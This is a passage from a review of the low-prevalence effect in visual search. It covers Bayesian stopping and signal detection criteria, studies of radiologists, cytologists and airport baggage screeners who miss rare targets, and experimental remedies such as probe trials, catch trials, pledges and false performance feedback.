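So far the observer has seen the whole display and only has to judge it. A real searcher also decides how much of it to look at. Suppose that a searcher has checked a share s of the places where a target could be, without error, and has found nothing. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability in searching*, uses Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability that a target is there anyway:

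probability of a target = (1 − s) × p / (1 − s × p)

Halfway through a search, this probability is 33% if prevalence is 50%, but only 1% if prevalence is 2%.

Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026) studied this situation in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search* by hiding part of the display. Targets appeared on 50% of trials in some blocks and 25% in others, and people learned after each trial whether they were right. If the visible half of a display contains no target, the formula gives a 33% chance of a hidden one at 50% prevalence and a 14% chance at 25%. In both cases, a person who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "absent", and will therefore miss every hidden target.

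People came close to doing this. When part of the display was visible, they rarely answered "present" if the target was in the hidden part. But when everything was hidden, they matched their answers to the prevalence. At 25% prevalence, always answering "absent" is right 75% of the time, while answering "present" at random on a quarter of trials is right 62.5% of the time. Manavalan and colleagues compared the data with several models and concluded that people used a mixture of strategies and combined prevalence with what they saw, but not in a fully Bayesian way.

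When nothing is hidden, the searcher chooses how much to check, and checking takes time. Fanshawe supposes that a searcher stops once the probability of a target falls below some threshold. If the threshold is 5%, the searcher has to check 94.7% of the places at 50% prevalence but only 52.6% at 10% prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the searcher doesn't have to check any.

Fanshawe applied this to two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists who looked for lesions in 30 chest X-rays. Half of the images were abnormal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. Radiologists spent longer on the normal images when they expected more abnormal ones.

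| Prevalence the radiologists expected | Time per normal image, first study | Time per normal image, second study |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.3 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| 50% | 14.9 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 73% | 17.1 seconds | 18.3 seconds |

If radiologists search at a constant speed, the times at 30% and 50% imply that they stopped when the probability of a lesion fell to between 16% and 19%. They would have searched only about half of the image when they expected few lesions. The times at 73% were not needed for this estimate, so they can be used to test it. The estimated stopping points predict about 17 seconds in both studies, which is almost exactly right for the first and about one second too short for the other. The fit is good, but there are only two such tests, and the calculation assumes that radiologists never overlook a lesion in a place they have checked.

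#### Why a rational searcher might stop halfway

Fanshawe's threshold describes when people stop, but not why stopping there would be worth it. That depends on how likely the next look is to find the target. In a display of 12 objects, the first object a person checks has a 1 in 24 chance of being the target at 50% prevalence and a 1 in 600 chance at 2%. That first look takes the same time in both cases but is 25 times less likely to succeed at 2%.

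However, this alone does not justify stopping partway. If the target is equally likely to be any of the objects, each rejected object slightly raises the chance that the next one is the target. If the search was worth starting, it is therefore worth finishing.

Stopping early makes sense if people check the most likely objects first. Suppose the six most promising objects include the target 90% of the time when there is one, and finding a target is worth the effort of 1,000 looks. A look is then worthwhile if its chance of finding the target is above 0.1%.

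| | Chance per look, first six objects | Chance per look, last six objects | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence | 7.5% | 1.5% | Check all 12 |
| 2% prevalence | 0.3% | 0.03% | Stop after six |

This searcher would miss 10% of the rare targets and none of the common ones without making any error of judgment. Real searchers tend to look at promising objects first, as in Chun and Wolfe's model, so the argument could apply to them.

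Some evidence suggests that people weigh time against success in this way. In *Humans trade off search costs and accuracy in a combined visual search* (Wagner, Henare and colleagues, 2022), paid participants chose between a target that was easy to judge once found and one that was difficult. They considered both search time and their likely accuracy. However, they were choosing which target to look for, not when to give up.

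### Whose payoffs count

Any criterion is ideal for some set of payoffs, so finding payoffs that fit one block of trials does not show that people are rational. The same payoffs must fit several blocks, and in the tool search they do not. The searchers' criterion of 1.37 at 2% prevalence would be ideal if empty displays mattered 3.4 times as much as displays with a tool, but their criterion at 50% prevalence would be ideal only if empty displays mattered nine times as much. The experiment did not change the payoffs between blocks.

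*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a framework in which people choose the best criterion for the situation as they understand it, but misjudge the base rate, the payoffs or how similar targets are to other items. On this view, the information someone needs to correct a poor criterion would depend on which of these they misjudged.

A searcher may also understand the payoffs perfectly but face different ones from their employer. Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon and a screener has a d′ of 3. For the screener, a false alarm means an argument with a passenger and a longer queue, while a miss will probably never be discovered, so suppose the screener considers the two equally bad. The employer considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows the best criterion for each and the results in 10,000 bags, ten of which contain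 a weapon.

| | Best c | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener's payoffs | 2.3 | 8 | 1 |
| Organization's payoffs | 0.8 | 2 | 117 |

Both policies are the best response to the same base rate, judged by different standards. The screener is not making a mistake by their own standards, but passengers would not accept the result.

### Searches that involve many decisions

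The formula for c* assumes that a searcher makes one judgment about one piece of evidence. Dividing the display into separate objects does not by itself change the ideal criterion much. If an observer checks all 12 objects with a d′ of 4.53 for each, as in the earlier calculation for the tool search, the ideal criterion for the whole display at 2% prevalence is about 1.06 instead of 1.04.

The formula is misleading when the searcher decides how much evidence to collect, because it treats d′ as fixed. When the observer in the earlier example starts to quit early, d′ drops from 3.7 to 3.0, so the ideal criterion at 2% prevalence rises from 1.04 to 1.3. The observer's own criterion is 1.0, so they would now appear slightly too lenient, although their real problem is that they don't look for long enough. Whether they should look for longer depends on the value of time, which the formula leaves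 out.

People may also collect evidence inefficiently before deciding. Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, tested whether people move their eyes to find a target in as few movements as possible, and found that they do not. A searcher could therefore choose the best answer for what they have seen and still miss targets that better-chosen glances would have revealed in the same time.

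Finally, a stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, but *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found no reduction when targets were rare. People averaged only 1.3 to 6.4 false alarms per session, though the researchers doubted that such low numbers could have completely hidden a fall. If the result is right, the extra misses there were not offset by fewer false alarms.

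## Airport screeners, cytologists and radiologists

Most studies that have counted professional searchers' misses found the low-prevalence effect, despite two reasons to think professionals might escape it. They know what their targets look like, and they know that a miss can be fatal, which should make them more willing to answer "present". A few studies of radiologists found no effect, but some of these measured accuracy in a way that cannot reveal a change of criterion.

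### Cervical slides

Cytologists examine cells under a microscope for signs of disease. In 2011, Karla Evans and other researchers tested two groups of cytologists who screened for cervical cancer, one in Boston and the other in South Wales, using photographs of cells taken through a microscope. Abnormalities appeared in 50% of the photographs in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. Both groups judged whether each photograph was normal or abnormal, and the South Wales group also marked where the abnormality was.

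| | Misses, 50% prevalence | Misses, 2% or 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17% | 30% |
| South Wales | 27% | 42% |

The two groups saw different photographs, so the table does not show that one was better than the other. Within each group, misses rose by about 14 percentage points when abnormalities were rare.

On the z scale used to calculate d′ and c, the hit rate fell by about 0.4 in both groups. It fell by about 0.8 among Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers when they searched for tools at 2% prevalence instead of 50%. The smaller drop may mean that expertise gives some protection. But the cytologists may also have brought a strict criterion from their work, where abnormal cells are rare, and kept some of it when half of the photographs were abnormal. They would then have missed more abnormal cells in that condition, making the drop look smaller.

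### Mammograms slipped into normal work

The cytologists knew they were in an experiment. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss rare cancers in their ordinary work by hiding test cases among real patients' mammograms at a large academic hospital.

Researchers chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and gave them fictitious names and records. Over nine months, they mixed these into the images that 14 breast-imaging specialists were reading for the screening service. The specialists had between 5 and 30 years of experience. Only one specialist read each test case, and the extra cancers raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. This kept the hospital from calling in a patient who did not exist.

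Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours. They now knew that they were in a study, and half of the cases showed cancer. The comparison excluded any case that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the error rates.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
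|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

Chance alone would not easily produce the difference in misses. The clinic miss rate is based on only 50 cancers, 15 of which were missed, so its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 44%. Even the lower end is above the 12% miss rate in the laboratory. The difference in false alarms was not significant.

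The radiologists gave heavy weight to misses in the clinic. By the formula for an ideal observer, a criterion of 0.16 at a prevalence of 0.3% would be best if judging a case with cancer correctly mattered about 270 times as much as judging a case without it correctly. If both mattered equally, the best policy would be to call almost nobody back.

A stricter criterion does not explain the whole result. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory d′ of 1.79 and only become stricter, a miss rate of 30% would have come with false alarms on about 10% of healthy cases, or five out of 50, but they made ten. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, which would lower the calculated d′.

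All 15 of the cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were found by at least one of six people in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. Six people reading the same image have six chances to find what one person overlooked, which makes the first result less impressive. The seven cancers that everybody found were not simply the easy ones, since the radiologist who chose the cases had rated six of them at the two hardest levels, compared with three of the other eight.

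#### Whether prevalence caused the difference

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues could not avoid this, because radiologists would notice if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at a realistic prevalence would need too many mammograms. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, since people should try harder when they think a patient's health depends on the answer.

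The change in criterion could also come partly from the different consequences of a false alarm. In the clinic, a radiologist who reports a suspicious shape sends a woman for more tests. In the laboratory, the same report has no consequences, so a sensible reader would be more willing to make it even if prevalence were the same.

A general advantage of reading in the laboratory is a less likely explanation. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that radiologists performed significantly better when they read the same mammograms in the clinic than in a laboratory. If that holds for other hospitals, the laboratory setting alone should not have helped Evans's radiologists find more cancers. But a reader can perform worse overall and still miss fewer cancers by calling back more women.

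### Airport screeners

In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues ran two experiments with 125 newly trained airport security officers and found that the officers too missed more weapons when weapons were rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how officers searched five sets of X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs. These items were common in the fourth set and rare in the others.

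Officers found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and they continued to do better in the fifth, although weapons had become rare again. Wolfe had earlier tested the same method on volunteers, who did a short block with many targets and full feedback before a long block with few targets and no feedback. He considers the airport result some evidence that the method also works for professionals. However, the officers had already completed four sets before the fifth, so some of their improvement over the early sets may have come from practice rather than from the burst of weapons.

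Experienced screeners also show the effect. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports an experiment with 71 professional screeners who had about two years' experience on average. Each took an hour-long test twice, three to five weeks apart. In one test, one in eight bags contained a gun, knife or homemade bomb, and in the other, one in two did. When weapons were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them, made fewer false alarms and spent less time on each image.

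The researchers told the screeners the prevalence in advance, but the screeners still adjusted their criterion during the test. After the first 20 minutes, they were stricter in the test with few weapons and more lenient in the test with many. Their criterion then stayed stable for the rest of the hour. This fits the evidence from volunteers that people learn prevalence mostly from the cases they see.

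The screeners' d′, calculated in the usual way, was higher when weapons were rare. Buser thinks it implausible that people see better when there is less to find, and attributes the difference to the assumption that the curves for harmless bags and target bags are equally wide. She estimated that the target curve is about one and a half times as wide as the other, and used a measure of sensitivity that allows for this. But she estimated the width from the change between the two tests by assuming that sensitivity was the same in both, so her calculation is not evidence that it was.

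Screeners encounter weapons at work far less often than the one in eight used in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that professionals respond to prevalence, but it does not show how many weapons they would miss at an airport.

### When radiologists' accuracy does not change

Radiologists were discussing the problem before psychologists took it up in 2005. In 1996, Egglin and Feinstein described "context bias", in which the cases a radiologist has just read influence how they judge the next one. Radiologists in their study read pulmonary arteriograms (X-ray images of the arteries in the lungs) and reported disease less readily when it was uncommon among the surrounding images.

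In 2003, David Gur and his colleagues reported a result that seemed to contradict this. They varied prevalence in a laboratory study with 14 readers and found no significant effect on the readers' accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve.

#### What the area under the curve measures

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion a reader could adopt. To draw one, researchers usually ask readers to rate their confidence that each image shows disease, instead of asking for a yes or no. They then treat each confidence level in turn as the cut-off for "present" and calculate the resulting hit and false-alarm rates.

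The area under this curve is the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a reader who always rates diseased cases above healthy ones.

Suppose a radiologist rates three cancers at 90, 70 and 50 out of 100, and three healthy women at 60, 40 and 20. The cancer has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs of a cancer and a healthy woman, so the area under the ROC curve is 8/9, or 0.89. If the radiologist calls back everybody rated 50 or above, they find all three cancers and call back one healthy woman.

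If cancer becomes rare and the radiologist lowers every rating by 15 points, the cancers are rated 75, 55 and 35, and the healthy cases 45, 25 and 5. The order of the six cases has not changed, so the area is still 0.89. But using the same rule for calling women back, the radiologist now misses one of the three cancers and makes no false alarms.

In signal detection theory, too, moving the criterion does not affect the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on d′ when the signal and noise distributions have equal width. The next table shows a reader with a d′ of 1.8, close to that of Evans's radiologists in the laboratory.

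| c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 12% | 27% | 0.90 |
| 0 | 18% | 18% | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 31% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 46% | 4% | 0.90 |

A radiologist could shift from the criterion in the top row to the one in the bottom row and miss almost four times as many cancers, and a study that reported only the area under the curve would find no effect of prevalence. The criterion a radiologist uses affects patients, but it cannot be determined from the area.

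Gur's readers may have shifted in this way. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) examined the confidence ratings from the earlier study. According to Evans and colleagues, the ratings changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a criterion shift. The 2003 result is therefore compatible with the finding that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and it agrees with the laboratory experiments in which d′ hardly changed.

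If readers had often stopped before reaching the diseased part of a rare abnormal image, they would have rated that image much like a healthy one, and the area under the ROC curve would have fallen. It stayed flat, which is some evidence that these readers searched about as thoroughly at low prevalence as at higher prevalence. But giving a careful rating to every image may itself encourage people to look longer.

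#### Changing only what radiologists expect

Fanshawe estimated when radiologists stop searching using two chest X-ray studies that changed only how many abnormal images the radiologists expected. In the first, *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues also tracked the radiologists' eyes and calculated ROC curves from their answers.

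The radiologists who expected more abnormal images looked at the images for longer, but they were no more accurate. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on finding lung cancer, similarly concludes that, with chest X-rays, expectations changed how people moved their eyes but not their diagnostic performance.

Prevalence may still affect radiologists. Half of the images were abnormal whatever the radiologists had been told, and in experiments with volunteers, misses depended more on the prevalence people experienced than on the prevalence they expected. The lowest prevalence the radiologists were told to expect was 30%, about a hundred times the rate of cancer in breast screening. With 15 abnormal images and 22 readers, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest difference in accuracy.

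The results also vary with the type of image. At lower prevalence, radiologists have missed more abnormalities, or been less confident about them, when reading mammograms, arteriograms and X-rays of injured ankles. The evidence from chest X-rays is weaker. Very few medical imaging studies have varied prevalence experimentally, and a systematic review in 2011 found only three.

### Radiologists who missed fewer of the rare lesions

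Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, counted misses directly, so the ROC explanation does not apply to their results. Ten radiologists and ten novices each judged 2,000 images of slices through the lungs. Half the images contained one of three kinds of lesion. The most common were bullae, air pockets that radiologists often don't mention because a single one has no medical importance. Ground-glass nodules, which can be an early sign of cancer, were less common, and cancers were the rarest.

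| | Share of images | Misses, radiologists | Misses, novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the common lesion significantly more often than either of the rare ones, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. The novices missed rarer lesions more often, but the differences were not significant.

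Nakashima and colleagues suggest that knowing how serious each lesion was protected the radiologists from the low-prevalence effect. That would fit the formula for the ideal criterion, in which a high penalty for missing a target can cancel the effect of its rarity. However, the experiment cannot separate the effects of seriousness and rarity, because the rarest lesion was also the most dangerous.

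The task was also very easy. A bulla looked like a black circle, a nodule like a gray one and a cancer like a white one, and all were clearly larger than the blood vessels around them. The researchers made them this distinct so that novices could do the task. The radiologists' d′ was about 4.6. Each saw only 40 cancers in the experiment, so a miss rate of 1.5% means the group missed about six out of 400. With so few misses, there was little room for prevalence to make a difference.

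Lesions as a whole were also common, so only certain types were rare, as in the airport game with 78 prohibited items. Nakashima and colleagues concluded that knowledge and searching for several lesions at once can weaken the effect, but not that radiologists are immune to it.

### How many real misses come from rarity

Field studies report many misses among professionals, but they usually can't show whether the low-prevalence effect is the cause. Targets are rare in all of these jobs, so there is usually no comparison with the same searchers when targets are common.

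#### Breast screening

In the study of hidden mammograms, radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, or 30%. At the 12% miss rate found in the laboratory, where cancers were common, they would have missed six, about 60% fewer. Wolfe notes that 30% is at the upper end of the usual estimate for breast screening, 20% to 30%, and suggests that "perhaps, half" of screening errors come from low prevalence.

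That is only a reasonable guess, because the hospital's test set was not a random sample of cancers. It covered a range of difficulty and included some mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal one or two years before the cancer was found. The agreement between 30% in the study and 20% to 30% in real screening could therefore be a coincidence. Some of the difference may also have arisen because false alarms in the laboratory were harmless, rather than because of prevalence.

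Cancer may also be the wrong target to use when measuring prevalence in mammography. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that cancer appears in about 0.5% of screening mammograms, but findings suspicious enough to need more tests may appear in 5% to 10%. If radiologists are searching for suspicious findings, their targets are 10 to 20 times as common as cancer, and rarity could affect their performance less than an experiment at 0.5% prevalence would suggest.

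Estimates of the miss rate depend on how researchers count missed cancers. One method is to re-examine the previous mammogram of a woman who now has cancer. Reviewers who know where the tumor is find more "missed" cancers than reviewers who don't, and Evans and colleagues cite estimates from 10% to 35%. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that up to half of cancers may show something on the earlier image, ranging from an obvious tumor to a minor mark that looked harmless. Readers can also miss a cancer because dense tissue hides it or because the image is poor.

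Another method counts interval cancers, which appear between screening visits. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, reviewed 158 from ten years of screening in the Dutch city. They attributed 26% to a technical error or a reader's mistake at the previous visit. Another 16% were not visible on a mammogram even at diagnosis, and in the remaining 58% the earlier mammogram had shown nothing suspicious.

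Even if rarity caused 60% of those 41 errors, it would account for only about 25 of the 158 interval cancers, or 16%, so it would be misleading to treat every interval cancer as a failure of attention. This figure does not cover all the harm from missed cancers, because it leaves out those that a reader missed at one visit and somebody found at the next.

#### Cervical screening

Relias Media's *Pap tests don't work as well as many believe* reports a Duke University analysis which found that smear tests detect only about half of cervical abnormalities. The cytologists in the 2011 experiment also missed many abnormalities, but a smear test can fail before anyone examines the sample.

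Eurocytology's *Screening error and need for quality assurance* reports that up to 10% of smears from women with early cervical cancer or its precursors may contain no abnormal cells. The doctor may have sampled the wrong area, or the cells may have stayed on the spatula. No reader could find an abnormality on such a slide at any prevalence. When abnormal cells are present, a reader may still overlook them because they are small, pale and few. The experiment used photographs of cells instead of whole slides, so its miss rates don't measure the difficulty of finding a few abnormal cells among thousands.

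#### Airport checkpoints

Airports test their checkpoints by sending people through with hidden weapons or imitation bombs, and the results vary widely. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker cite a report of miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. Buser analyzed four years of covert tests at one European airport, 1,194 in all, and found that screeners missed 20.5% of the items.

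Real weapons are rare at every airport, so rarity alone cannot explain why one figure is almost five times the other. The tests may have used items that were not equally hard to detect, and screeners may have had different training and equipment. Screeners can also fail a covert test for reasons other than misreading an X-ray image, for example if the weapon is on the tester's body or if an officer opens the right bag and doesn't find it.

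The European airport also projected fake weapons onto 2.9% of its X-ray images to monitor its screeners. Screeners who found more of the fake weapons also found more of the hidden items in covert tests, so part of the variation comes from differences in screeners' skill. To estimate how much comes from rarity, researchers would have to show the same screeners the same items when weapons were common, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

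## Attempts to reduce the misses

Researchers have tried to reduce misses by making people search for longer, adding targets, changing people's motives and using more than one reader. Many of these remedies failed. Most of those that worked made people more willing to answer "present", so false alarms rose as misses fell. A signed pledge and extra displays with known targets may have improved people's ability to tell targets from distractors, but only in searches for letters.

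Reducing misses can produce many more false alarms if d′ stays the same. The radiologists who read hidden test mammograms during their normal work missed 30% of the cancers and called back 20% of the healthy women, for a d′ of 1.37. Among 10,000 women screened, about 30 have cancer, at the lower of the two rates Wolfe gives for North America. A remedy that cut misses to 12% without changing d′ would find 5.4 more of those cancers but raise the false-alarm rate to 42%. The radiologists would call back about 2,200 more healthy women, or roughly 400 for each extra cancer found. If the remedy also raised d′ to 1.79, the value in the laboratory session, they would call back about 130 more healthy women for each extra cancer.

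The table lists remedies from four sets of experiments, all on volunteers. Each remedy was compared with the same kind of search without it, except for the catch trials, which replaced a second reader.

| Remedy | Search and prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of common targets, with feedback | Simulated baggage, 2% | Fewer | More | About the same |
| Extra displays with known targets | Letters, 10% | Fewer | No reliable change | Too few false alarms to calculate |
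| Catch trials instead of a second reader | Blurred disks, 4% | Probably fewer | Almost three times as many | About the same |
| False reports of many misses | Mammograms, 4% | Fewer | More | No reliable change |
| False reports of many misses and false alarms | Mammograms, 4% | No reliable change | More | No reliable change |
| Signed pledge | Letters, 4% | Fewer | No reliable change | Higher |
| Signed pledge | Mammograms, 4% | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
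| Text about saving lives | Mammograms, 4% | Fewer | No reliable change | No reliable change |

### Making people search for longer

In 2007, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested possible remedies in seven experiments. One remedy was to make people search longer, on the theory that they miss rare targets because they give up too soon. Giving "speeding tickets" for fast answers had little effect, and Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, conclude from the experiments that longer search times alone do not reduce misses in a difficult search.

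In 2010, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe showed people half of the objects in a display, then the other half, to encourage a more thorough search. The low-prevalence effect remained. One possible reason is that each half contains a target only half as often as the whole display, so people have even less reason to keep looking at it.

Two laboratories used eye trackers to show people, while they searched, which parts of the display they had not looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) that people did not search more thoroughly and the effect was as large as before.

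More time can help if people use it to search. In the go/no-go experiment, students who had no "absent" key and saw each display for longer missed far fewer letters. *Errors in visual search* suggests that misses of clearly visible targets are almost entirely random and may be hard to reduce without more time and attention.

A remedy can reduce misses without reducing the low-prevalence effect. When Miyazaki videotaped people as they searched, they found more targets overall, but the gap in detection between rare and common targets was no smaller. Many of the experiments below tested only rare targets, so although people missed fewer of them, we can't tell whether the gap shrank.

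### Adding targets to the search

Another approach is to raise the prevalence that people experience. One of the 2007 experiments did this by adding a second, common target. When people searched for any kind of tool, including a common tool made them better at finding a rare one. But a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1%.

The most successful of the seven experiments added bursts of trials in which targets were common. In the procedure Chen and Howe describe, people searched simulated baggage, starting with 300 training trials in which half the bags held a target. They then did 1,000 trials at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 trials at 50% prevalence with feedback. Their miss rate was no higher in the 2% trials than in the bursts. But false alarms rose and d′ hardly changed, so the bursts seem to have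 kept people at a criterion suited to common targets.

The bursts added 400 searches to a task with only 20 rare targets. They raised the overall prevalence from 2% to about 16%, so it is not surprising that people behaved as if targets were less rare. It is unclear how often a workplace would need to repeat the bursts. Chen and Howe say that the effect of a high-prevalence block wears off within a few dozen trials, but in the skin-lesion study the effect of a feedback block lasted more than a day.

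#### Spreading the extra targets out

Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra trials have to come together. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among 12 shapes, with a target on 10% of 250 trials and no feedback. Another block added 50 trials with feedback. One group did these together in the middle of the block, and half contained a T. The other group did them as "probe trials" scattered through the block, and all contained a T. Both versions reduced misses by about the same amount, with no reliable change in false alarms, and students took about 0.23 seconds longer to answer "absent".

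The next experiment tested whether probes help people find targets other than the ones in the probes. In it, 160 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of 150 ordinary trials. The researchers then added 50 probes and varied how many contained each letter. The table's middle column counts ordinary trials and probes together, and its last column gives the improvement in the hit rate on ordinary trials, in standard deviations.

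| Share of probes with this letter | Prevalence of the letter, including probes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Probes did not help students find a letter that never appeared in them, even though the probes doubled the share of displays containing either letter, from 20% to 40%. The missing letter's share of all displays fell slightly, from 10% to 7.5%. Probes therefore seem to work by raising the prevalence of a particular target, much like the common tool that helped people find a rare tool.

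A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 objects. Their hit rate rose from 68% to 76% when the block included probes. They failed to look at the target on 12.5% of target trials instead of 17.8%, but they did not become reliably better at recognizing targets they had looked at. In both blocks, they inspected roughly 16 or 17 objects before answering "absent". On displays without a target, their first dozen or so glances went more often to shapes resembling the most common probe letter when the block included probes. The probes seem to have changed where the students looked, with little effect on how long they searched or how strictly they judged each object.

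Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that probes may increase sensitivity. The false alarms alone are weak evidence for that, because there were so few. In their fourth experiment, hit rates rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If the false-alarm rate started at 1% and only the criterion changed, the rate would have risen to about 1.5%. That increase could be hard to detect, since the average false-alarm rate in the first experiment was 1.1% with a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. The eye movements are stronger evidence, because a more lenient criterion would not by itself direct people's eyes to the target.

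The fourth experiment also compared probes with and without feedback in 81 students. Without feedback, probes helped only for the letter that appeared in 80% of them. With feedback, students also improved on the other letter, though the evidence was marginal. Students without feedback missed about 30% of the probes, and the probes they missed could not change how common targets seemed to them.

Probes also add searches. In the fourth experiment, 50 additional searches produced a 5.7-point improvement, which amounts to fewer than two extra letters found among the 30 in the ordinary trials. The added searches might be easier to justify if targets were rarer and people missed more of them, but all of these experiments used a prevalence of 10% for each target.

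#### Catch trials or a second reader

Breast Screen Victoria, a screening service in Australia, has two radiologists read every mammogram and a third decide when they disagree. Chen and Howe wondered whether the second radiologist's time would be better spent on images with known cancers. They compared the two systems in a simulation in which 14 volunteers searched for a faint letter T in visual noise. A T, representing a malignant tumor, appeared on 4% of the images, and an L, representing a benign one, appeared on another 4%.

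In the double-reading system, two people searched each image and a reviewer settled disagreements. In the other system, one person searched each image and used the time saved for catch trials, which always contained a target and gave feedback. Catch trials raised the overall prevalence to 44%. The researchers told people why they had added these images, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists about them. Reviewers then checked every image that the single reader had marked.

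Catch trials probably led the volunteers to find more Ts but also to make more false alarms, and the evidence for a higher d′ was weak. In a second experiment, the targets were disks with blurred edges, more like real tumors and easier to confuse with the background. False alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

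Catch trials worked fairly well given that only one person read each image. If each reader finds 70% of the targets, two readers miss targets independently, and a reviewer confirms a real target 90% of the time, double reading would detect 87% of the targets. A single reader with two reviewers would have to find 88% to match that. The single readers in the experiment must therefore have found considerably more targets than before, unless pairs tended to miss the same ones. However, there were too many false alarms for the improvement to be worthwhile.

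### False reports and appeals to motivation

People can also become more willing to answer "present" if they merely believe they are missing targets. Schwark and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a letter search in which 20% of the displays without a target were followed by a message that the person had missed one. Misses fell and false alarms rose. But people also gained points for right answers and lost them for wrong ones, so the false messages might not have worked without the points.

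Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested feedback without points. Sixty volunteers without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass pasted in, and could correct their previous answer. Between blocks, a message told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. A second group was told that they were missing about 16.5%, and a third received no message.

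People who received bad reports on their performance missed fewer cancers than those who received no reports, but they made more false alarms and took longer to clear an empty image. Their criterion became more liberal, but d′ did not reliably change. Good reports had no effect. The group with bad reports also rated their own effort and motivation lowest, which suggests that their answers changed because of what they believed about their misses, not because they were more enthusiastic about the task.

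In a second experiment, people who received bad reports were also told that they were making false alarms on 15% to 18% of the healthy images, compared with 5% for most people. They still made more false alarms than people who received no reports, although one would expect this information to make them more careful about answering "cancer". Misses did not reliably fall. With 20 people in each group, the evidence was too weak to show whether a smaller benefit remained.

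An employer could hardly keep giving reviewers false reports about misses for long, because reviewers who found out might also stop believing accurate ones. Probe trials and catch trials can supply true reports, because whoever inserts the targets knows where they are.

#### Pledges and persuasive texts

Kunar and colleagues also tried milder ways to motivate people. Twenty people read that rare targets matter in cancer and airport screening, signed a promise to search as well as they could, and then searched for a T among Ls at 4% prevalence. They missed fewer Ts than 20 people who had signed nothing, and their d′ was higher. The pledge had no effect when other volunteers searched mammograms.

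Kunar and colleagues suggest that the pledge may have added little because mammograms already motivate people. But in their last experiment, volunteers who read an emotional text about misdiagnosis and saving lives missed fewer targets in mammograms, and took longer to clear empty images, than volunteers who read a neutral text about screening. Mammograms alone had evidently not motivated people fully.

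The pledge included a similar statement about cancer, so it is odd that only one of the two worked on the same images. With only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The emotional text made the criterion more liberal (p = .04) without a reliable change in false alarms or d′, though a slightly higher d′ may have hidden a small rise in false alarms. Professionals who read mammograms every day may also respond less to a reminder of why their work matters.

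#### Paying more for rare targets

Navalpakkam and colleagues found that higher rewards cancelled the effect of prevalence when people looked for a single kind of target, but this has been harder to achieve with several kinds.

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people missed the rarest of three targets at a higher rate than the most common one, even though the rewards exactly offset the difference in frequency. The rarest target appeared on 20 of 400 trials and earned seven points, while the most common appeared on 140 trials and earned one. People who prioritised each target by its frequency times its value should therefore have treated the two alike.

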